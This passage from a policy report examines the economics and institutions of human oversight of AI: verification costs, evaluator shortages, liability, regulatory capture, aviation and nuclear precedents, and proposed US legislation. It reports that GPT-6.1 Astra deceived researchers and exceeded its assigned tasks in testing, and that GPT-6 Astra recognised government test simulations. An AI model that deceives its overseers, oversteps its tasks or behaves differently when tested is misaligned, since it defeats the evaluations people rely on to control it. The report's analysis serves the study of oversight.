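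Planting errors that the inspector already knows about would be far cheaper. Articles 14 and 26 don't require organisations to do this, but the coming standards could recommend it, and the delay gives regulators time to try it. Without a test of this kind, an organisation could formally comply for years while its overseers' skills faded, and neither it nor the regulator would find out.

### How far AI explains the shortage

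Most of the evidence indicates that capacity at the specialist institutes has grown more slowly than the need for it. AISI's technical team roughly tripled in 15 months, and its growth then appears to have slowed. Over the same period, models became able to work for much longer on their own, and AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks they could complete was doubling every few months. It wrote in October that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier systems. Staff numbers do not have to grow as fast as model capabilities, because better tools let each tester do more. But the July incident shows that safeguards can fall behind even where staff numbers are rising.

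The United States is the main exception. Departures, vacant leadership posts and the halt in publishing have weakened its centre, and cuts in 2025 removed experienced technologists from other parts of the government. An executive order in June 2026 gave the Treasury and the National Security Agency instructions on AI, so some expertise may have grown out of public view. The known losses came from decisions about budgets, staffing and control, and a future government could reverse most of them.

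AI progress contributes to the shortage without anyone losing skills. Models become harder to test, for example when they recognise a simulation, and people who understand them become so valuable to companies that governments struggle to hire them. No audit or staffing record described here shows that officials have become worse at evaluating AI because they use it. Nobody seems to have tested for this, though AISI and other agencies now use AI to read transcripts that are too long for people to read in full.

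AISI's growth also suggests that, for now, a government can build this capacity quickly. It grew from no technical staff to more than 100 in about three years, largely by hiring people who had learned their skills at AI companies and universities. Another government with enough money could probably do the same if those companies and universities still train more people than they need and some of those people are willing to leave.

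## Economic and political incentives to maintain or neglect oversight

Even where enough experts exist, someone has to be willing to pay them to check AI's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that competition pushes companies to use unchecked AI work, because AI keeps getting cheaper while human checking does not.

### Two costs and four zones

Every task in their model has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

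w × t / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time it takes for the quality of the work to become clear, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was worth backing. The model counts the whole wait, and not just the hours spent checking, because whoever approved the work stays responsible for it in the meantime. Experienced people can foresee an outcome sooner, so their experience lowers the cost. But if an expert works twice as fast as a colleague and charges three times as much, checking costs 50 percent more.

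A company automates a task when AI does it for less than a person's wage. It has the result checked only if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay for safety on that task. These two decisions produce four zones, shown here with illustrative examples.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: a short program with good tests | Runaway risk zone: a ten-year investment plan |
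| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: repairing a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone: choosing a founder's successor |

Most early AI products were in the safe industrial zone, since people can judge a chatbot's answer or a picture in seconds. Cheaper computing makes more tasks cheap to automate, which moves them from the bottom row to the top. If checking doesn't also get cheaper, more of them end up in the runaway risk zone. A loss of human experience makes this worse because tasks become harder to check and move from the left column to the right. Besides the decline in junior training, Catalini and colleagues describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts record what they know and companies use the records to train the AI that replaces them.

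### Why unchecked work can pay

Suppose an engineering firm can have an AI-written report checked for $3,000. An unchecked report has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm, and a reviewer catches four out of five dangerous errors. On average, a check prevents $8,000 of harm, which is well above its cost. But if the firm pays for only a fifth of any harm, a check saves it just $1,600, so the firm makes more money by skipping the check. Checking would save the firm money only if it had to pay for more than 37.5 percent of the harm.

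Catalini and colleagues call the harm that falls on others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because unchecked output looks like useful work. They measure it by multiplying the amount of AI labour by the unverified share and by how far the AI departs from what people want. If half of 100 units of AI labour are verified and the AI is 90 percent aligned, 5 of the 50 unverified units are harmful. Most unchecked work may therefore be good, which makes it even more tempting to skip the checks.

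Lost skill also weakens the incentive to check. If the firm's reviewers caught only 30 percent of dangerous errors, a check would prevent $3,000 of harm, the same amount it costs. If they caught fewer, even a firm that paid for all the harm would save money by dropping the checks, unless it could retrain its reviewers cheaply.

### Whether human checking can scale

In the model, AI eventually becomes able to do nearly every task, while human experience limits how many tasks people can verify. This result assumes that wages and verification budgets stay fixed. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that both would change in practice. For example, new liability rules could make companies willing to spend more on checking.

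Part of the result also follows from the model's definitions, which class any check a machine can perform as execution rather than human verification. When Lean checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the only human verification by this definition was deciding whether the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis. If human verification is whatever tools cannot yet do, it will seem hard to scale even in a field where people can trust far more work than before.

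People can also check large volumes of routine work by sampling it. A reviewer who finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen items can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, whether the AI produced ten thousand items or ten million. Sampling is much less useful for rare disasters. To rule out an error rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence, the reviewer would need to check about 300,000 items and find no errors. Sampling also doesn't help with a single irreversible decision.

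The paper accepts that better monitoring, simulated practice and tools that extend people's abilities could lower the cost of verification. It claims that unaided human time does not scale, which is easier to defend than the claim that oversight cannot keep up.

Catalini and colleagues warn against having AI check AI, because both may make the same mistakes. They model this as a penalty, which they assume is large. The correlations Gorbett and colleagues measured suggest a more moderate view. In the earlier example of two models with 10 percent error rates, the second model still stopped more than half of the false claims the first one accepted.

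The model's main measure of risk can also miss unchecked work. The measure is the share of tasks AI can do minus the share people can verify. Suppose AI can do 50 of 100 tasks and people can verify 50, but only 30 tasks are in both groups. The measured gap is zero, so the model predicts no pressure on the AI to drift from what people want, although AI could be doing 20 tasks that people can't verify. Sorting tasks into the four zones would identify those 20, so the zones are a better guide than the gap for an organisation deciding what to automate.

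### Higher pay for evaluators

If evaluators are scarce, their pay should rise and attract more people. This works quickly when people already have the right skills. In October 2025, Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to write and grade training material for AI developers, said it paid more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. That is roughly 35 minutes of work per person per day, so most of them probably had other jobs.

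Developers pay for this grading because it improves their products. They have less reason to pay someone who might delay a release. Higher pay also makes each check more expensive in the years before new evaluators finish training. If the engineering firm had to pay for half of any harm, a check would save it $4,000, so it would buy the check at $3,000 but not at $6,000.

### Certified work

Buyers who cannot judge AI's work may pay extra for work that someone they trust has certified. This improves safety only if buyers can tell a good certificate from a worthless one and are the ones who suffer if the work is bad. A hospital has good reason to want its scans read reliably, but a company buying an AI agent has less reason to care whether criminals could use the same model to attack someone else.

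The certifier's independence also matters. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent tests showed that 59 percent did. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

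The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which change mattered most. But the auditors in both groups came from the same profession, so incentives explain much of the difference in their reports. An AI company could likewise hire very capable evaluators and still get unreliable reports.

Public certification of medical AI is more developed. Rost gives the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the top rating for accountability because it reviews devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions and can recall products. By early 2025, the agency had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, about three quarters of them in radiology. None of the devices used generative AI, so this record shows only that certification can work for narrow systems whose performance reviewers can still assess.

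### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a company a reason to check its work by making it pay for harm it causes. This incentive works best when the victim can find the error and trace it to the company. In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report that contained invented references. Deloitte had used AI on the report. The refund gave consultants a reason to check their references, but it happened only because a university researcher caught mistakes that the government's reviewers had missed.

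New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They make it easier for injured people to prove their case when a product is very complex. They cover injury and property damage but not purely financial losses, so a company that lost money because of bad AI advice would need another legal route.

Liability also fails when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. If the engineering firm had only $300,000, it could not lose more than that. A $3,000 check would save it only $2,400 on average, so it would still skip the check. Compulsory insurance could solve this. An insurer that covered the full $1 million would need to charge at least $10,000 for an unchecked report and $2,000 for a checked one, so checking would pay for itself.

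Insurers can offer that discount only if they can tell good checking from bad. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from poorly performing AI tools through Armilla, a company that tests a tool first and pays out if the tool later performs much worse. This gives a private company a reason to employ evaluators. But other insurers have tried to avoid such risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims.

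Many of an insurer's customers may use the same AI model, so one fault could lead to claims from all of them at once. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1 percent chance of a claim, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than 20. If a single fault would affect all 1,000, the insurer has a 99 percent chance of no claims and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. The average is the same, but a small insurer could not survive 1,000 claims at once. Insurance is therefore better suited to ordinary mistakes by individual companies than to the disasters that worry safety researchers most. Governments would have to set rules for those disasters or provide the cover.

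### How regulators become dependent on companies

Governments have their own reasons to neglect oversight. Companies know more about their products than regulators do, and they employ most of the people who understand those products. A regulator that relies on companies for information, and whose staff hope to work for them later, may start to see problems the way the companies do. Critics call it regulatory capture when a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control.

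Delegation can deepen this dependence. A regulator short of staff may let companies do part of its checking, so its own engineers do less of the work they learn from. The regulator then has more reason to delegate checks on the next product too.

Weak evaluators may also fail to notice that they are weak. Suppose companies break the rules 100 times a year. Skilled inspectors find 80 violations, but after years of budget cuts, less skilled inspectors find 30. A legislature that looked only at the number of violations found might conclude that companies had become safer, and it might cut the inspection budget again.

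All three problems could keep oversight weak for a long time. American aviation is a useful test of whether they also make the loss irreversible, because regulators there have delegated work to manufacturers for decades.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Congress's auditors reported in 2004 that people and companies acting on the agency's behalf did more than 90 percent of its certification work. A 2005 rule let the FAA authorise a manufacturer to run its own certification unit and choose the unit's members. Boeing's unit eventually had about 1,500 people, and just over 40 FAA staff oversaw them.

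The FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down automatically in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

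Boeing's employees also had reason to keep quiet. A House of Representatives investigation published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the certification staff who responded reported possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Lack of expertise was only part of the problem. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing prepared a fix, because its managers judged that warning pilots would control the risk. None of the main investigations tested whether delegation had made FAA engineers less skilled. The case is therefore good evidence that delegation can leave a regulator badly informed, but weaker evidence that it erodes expertise.

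### What changed after the crashes

The FAA was able to take back some of the work. In November 2019, it decided that its own inspectors, instead of Boeing's, would issue the final safety certificate for every new 737 MAX. A law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve the members of manufacturers' certification units. The law also restricted the FAA from delegating the certification of new safety-critical features until it had checked the assumptions about how pilots would respond, and introduced penalties for companies that pressured their certification staff.

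An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that made retaliation harder, though still possible. A month earlier, a panel covering an unused door had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. According to *The New York Times*, Boeing then failed 33 of the 89 product audits in an FAA production inspection. The FAA's head told the Senate that the agency had been too hands-off and relied too much on paperwork audits.

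The law had focused on how the FAA certifies designs, but the door panel failure exposed weak oversight of manufacturing. In October 2024, the inspector general judged that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were ineffective. The FAA meanwhile sent more inspectors into the factories and limited the number of aircraft Boeing could build. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing some safety certificates, in alternate weeks.

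So far, the reform has restored some of the FAA's control without proving that its staff detect errors better. To show whether they do, the agency would have to publish how many known faults its inspectors catch. Still, the FAA does not fit the strict definition of a governance trap, because it took work back from Boeing within months of deciding to.

### Nuclear regulation after Three Mile Island

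The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to a broader rebuilding of oversight. A valve stuck open, operators misread what was happening and reduced the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission blamed poor training and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which it said paid too little attention to the people running the plants. The NRC then placed inspectors at every plant and strengthened its requirements for operator training and simulators.

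The industry also created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in the same year. Plant owners had a strong reason to support it, since another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. Its ratings came to affect what owners paid for insurance. The institute recruited its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, from the US Navy, which had run reactors since the 1950s and had experts whose skills did not depend on the civilian industry.

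The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, reports that significant events fell from 2.38 per American reactor in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997. The reforms probably contributed, although operators were also gaining experience and few new plants were opening. Regulators still faced pressure. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant delay inspecting the lid, partly to limit the owner's costs.

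These cases suggest that a disaster can force a government to rebuild oversight if people see the harm, know what caused it and can still find experts. Some AI accidents would meet these conditions, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's computers, but giving millions of people slightly worse advice might not. Waiting for a disaster before rebuilding oversight is also dangerous, particularly if the first one is much worse than Three Mile Island.

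### OpenAI withholds a model

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own evaluations. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks during internal testing.

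OpenAI's testers found a problem, and the company gave up a product it had planned to launch in October. This is good evidence that competition does not always defeat oversight. OpenAI may have been able to bear the loss because it had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month. It also set the standard, ran the tests and decided what to disclose, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would apply the same standard if it were losing customers to a rival.

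Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Other companies then became more interested in those practices, he writes. This would help more with practices that recruits can see, such as publishing risk reports, than with the unaided skill of a company's reviewers, which recruits cannot easily compare. Amodei is also an interested party, and he accepts in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

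### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI, and slower development overall. The evaluators would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some.

Such evaluators would reduce the information problem that the FAA had with Boeing, because they could see unreleased models and talk to the engineers. They would also learn from work that outsiders rarely encounter. Unlike Boeing's certification staff, who were company employees, they would come from outside. But after years inside a company, they may come to share its views and may hope for a job there. The NRC faces the same risk with its inspectors at nuclear plants, so it limits how long each one can stay at a site. A law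 on AI evaluators could set similar limits and have a public fund pay the evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment.

An earlier draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would do less to protect evaluators' independence. AI companies could pay their evaluators as long as the pay did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. That rule would prevent bonuses for favourable reports, but an evaluator chosen by the company would still have an incentive to please it in the hope of being hired again.

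The draft would also let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, so the burden of proof would fall on the government. A model may recognise the government testers' simulations, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's investigation, and leave them unable to tell whether it is dangerous. Under the draft, the company could then release it. If the company had to show that the model was safe, the same uncertainty would delay the release, and the company would have a reason to help pay for better tests.

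### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics from opposite sides have accused Anthropic of shaping regulation to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan in Amodei's November essay "regulatory capture". He objects that large companies can afford the fixed costs of assessments and audits but start-ups cannot. A $5 million audit would take 0.1 percent of annual revenue at a company earning $5 billion and 50 percent at one earning $10 million.

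A threshold could exempt small companies. The October draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks wrote then that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, so Congress could let a regulator raise it. But a small company can also build a dangerous model, so exemptions should not depend on size alone.

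In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the draft is much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

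Both complaints could be right about different parts of the bill, since a law can burden start-ups and still be too lenient with the largest companies. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. That is a good reason to have other people write the rules, but it doesn't show that outside testing is a bad idea. To judge a company's proposal on its merits, Congress needs technical advisers who do not work for the industry, but governments struggle to hire people with that expertise.

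### Washington after the midterm elections

Companies still do most oversight voluntarily. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. As of early December, VandeHei and Allen had found no new laws and no real enforcement.

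The November 2026 midterms may have changed the prospects for AI legislation. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. In its post-election analysis, Transformer judged strong legislation much more likely than before, but found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local contests. A bill would still need the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

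Congress can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's agreement, so it could get information that voluntary arrangements do not guarantee. It used these powers to obtain Boeing's internal records when it investigated the 737 MAX. The aviation reform that followed passed a Democratic House and a Republican Senate, and Trump signed it in December 2020, about 21 months after the second crash.
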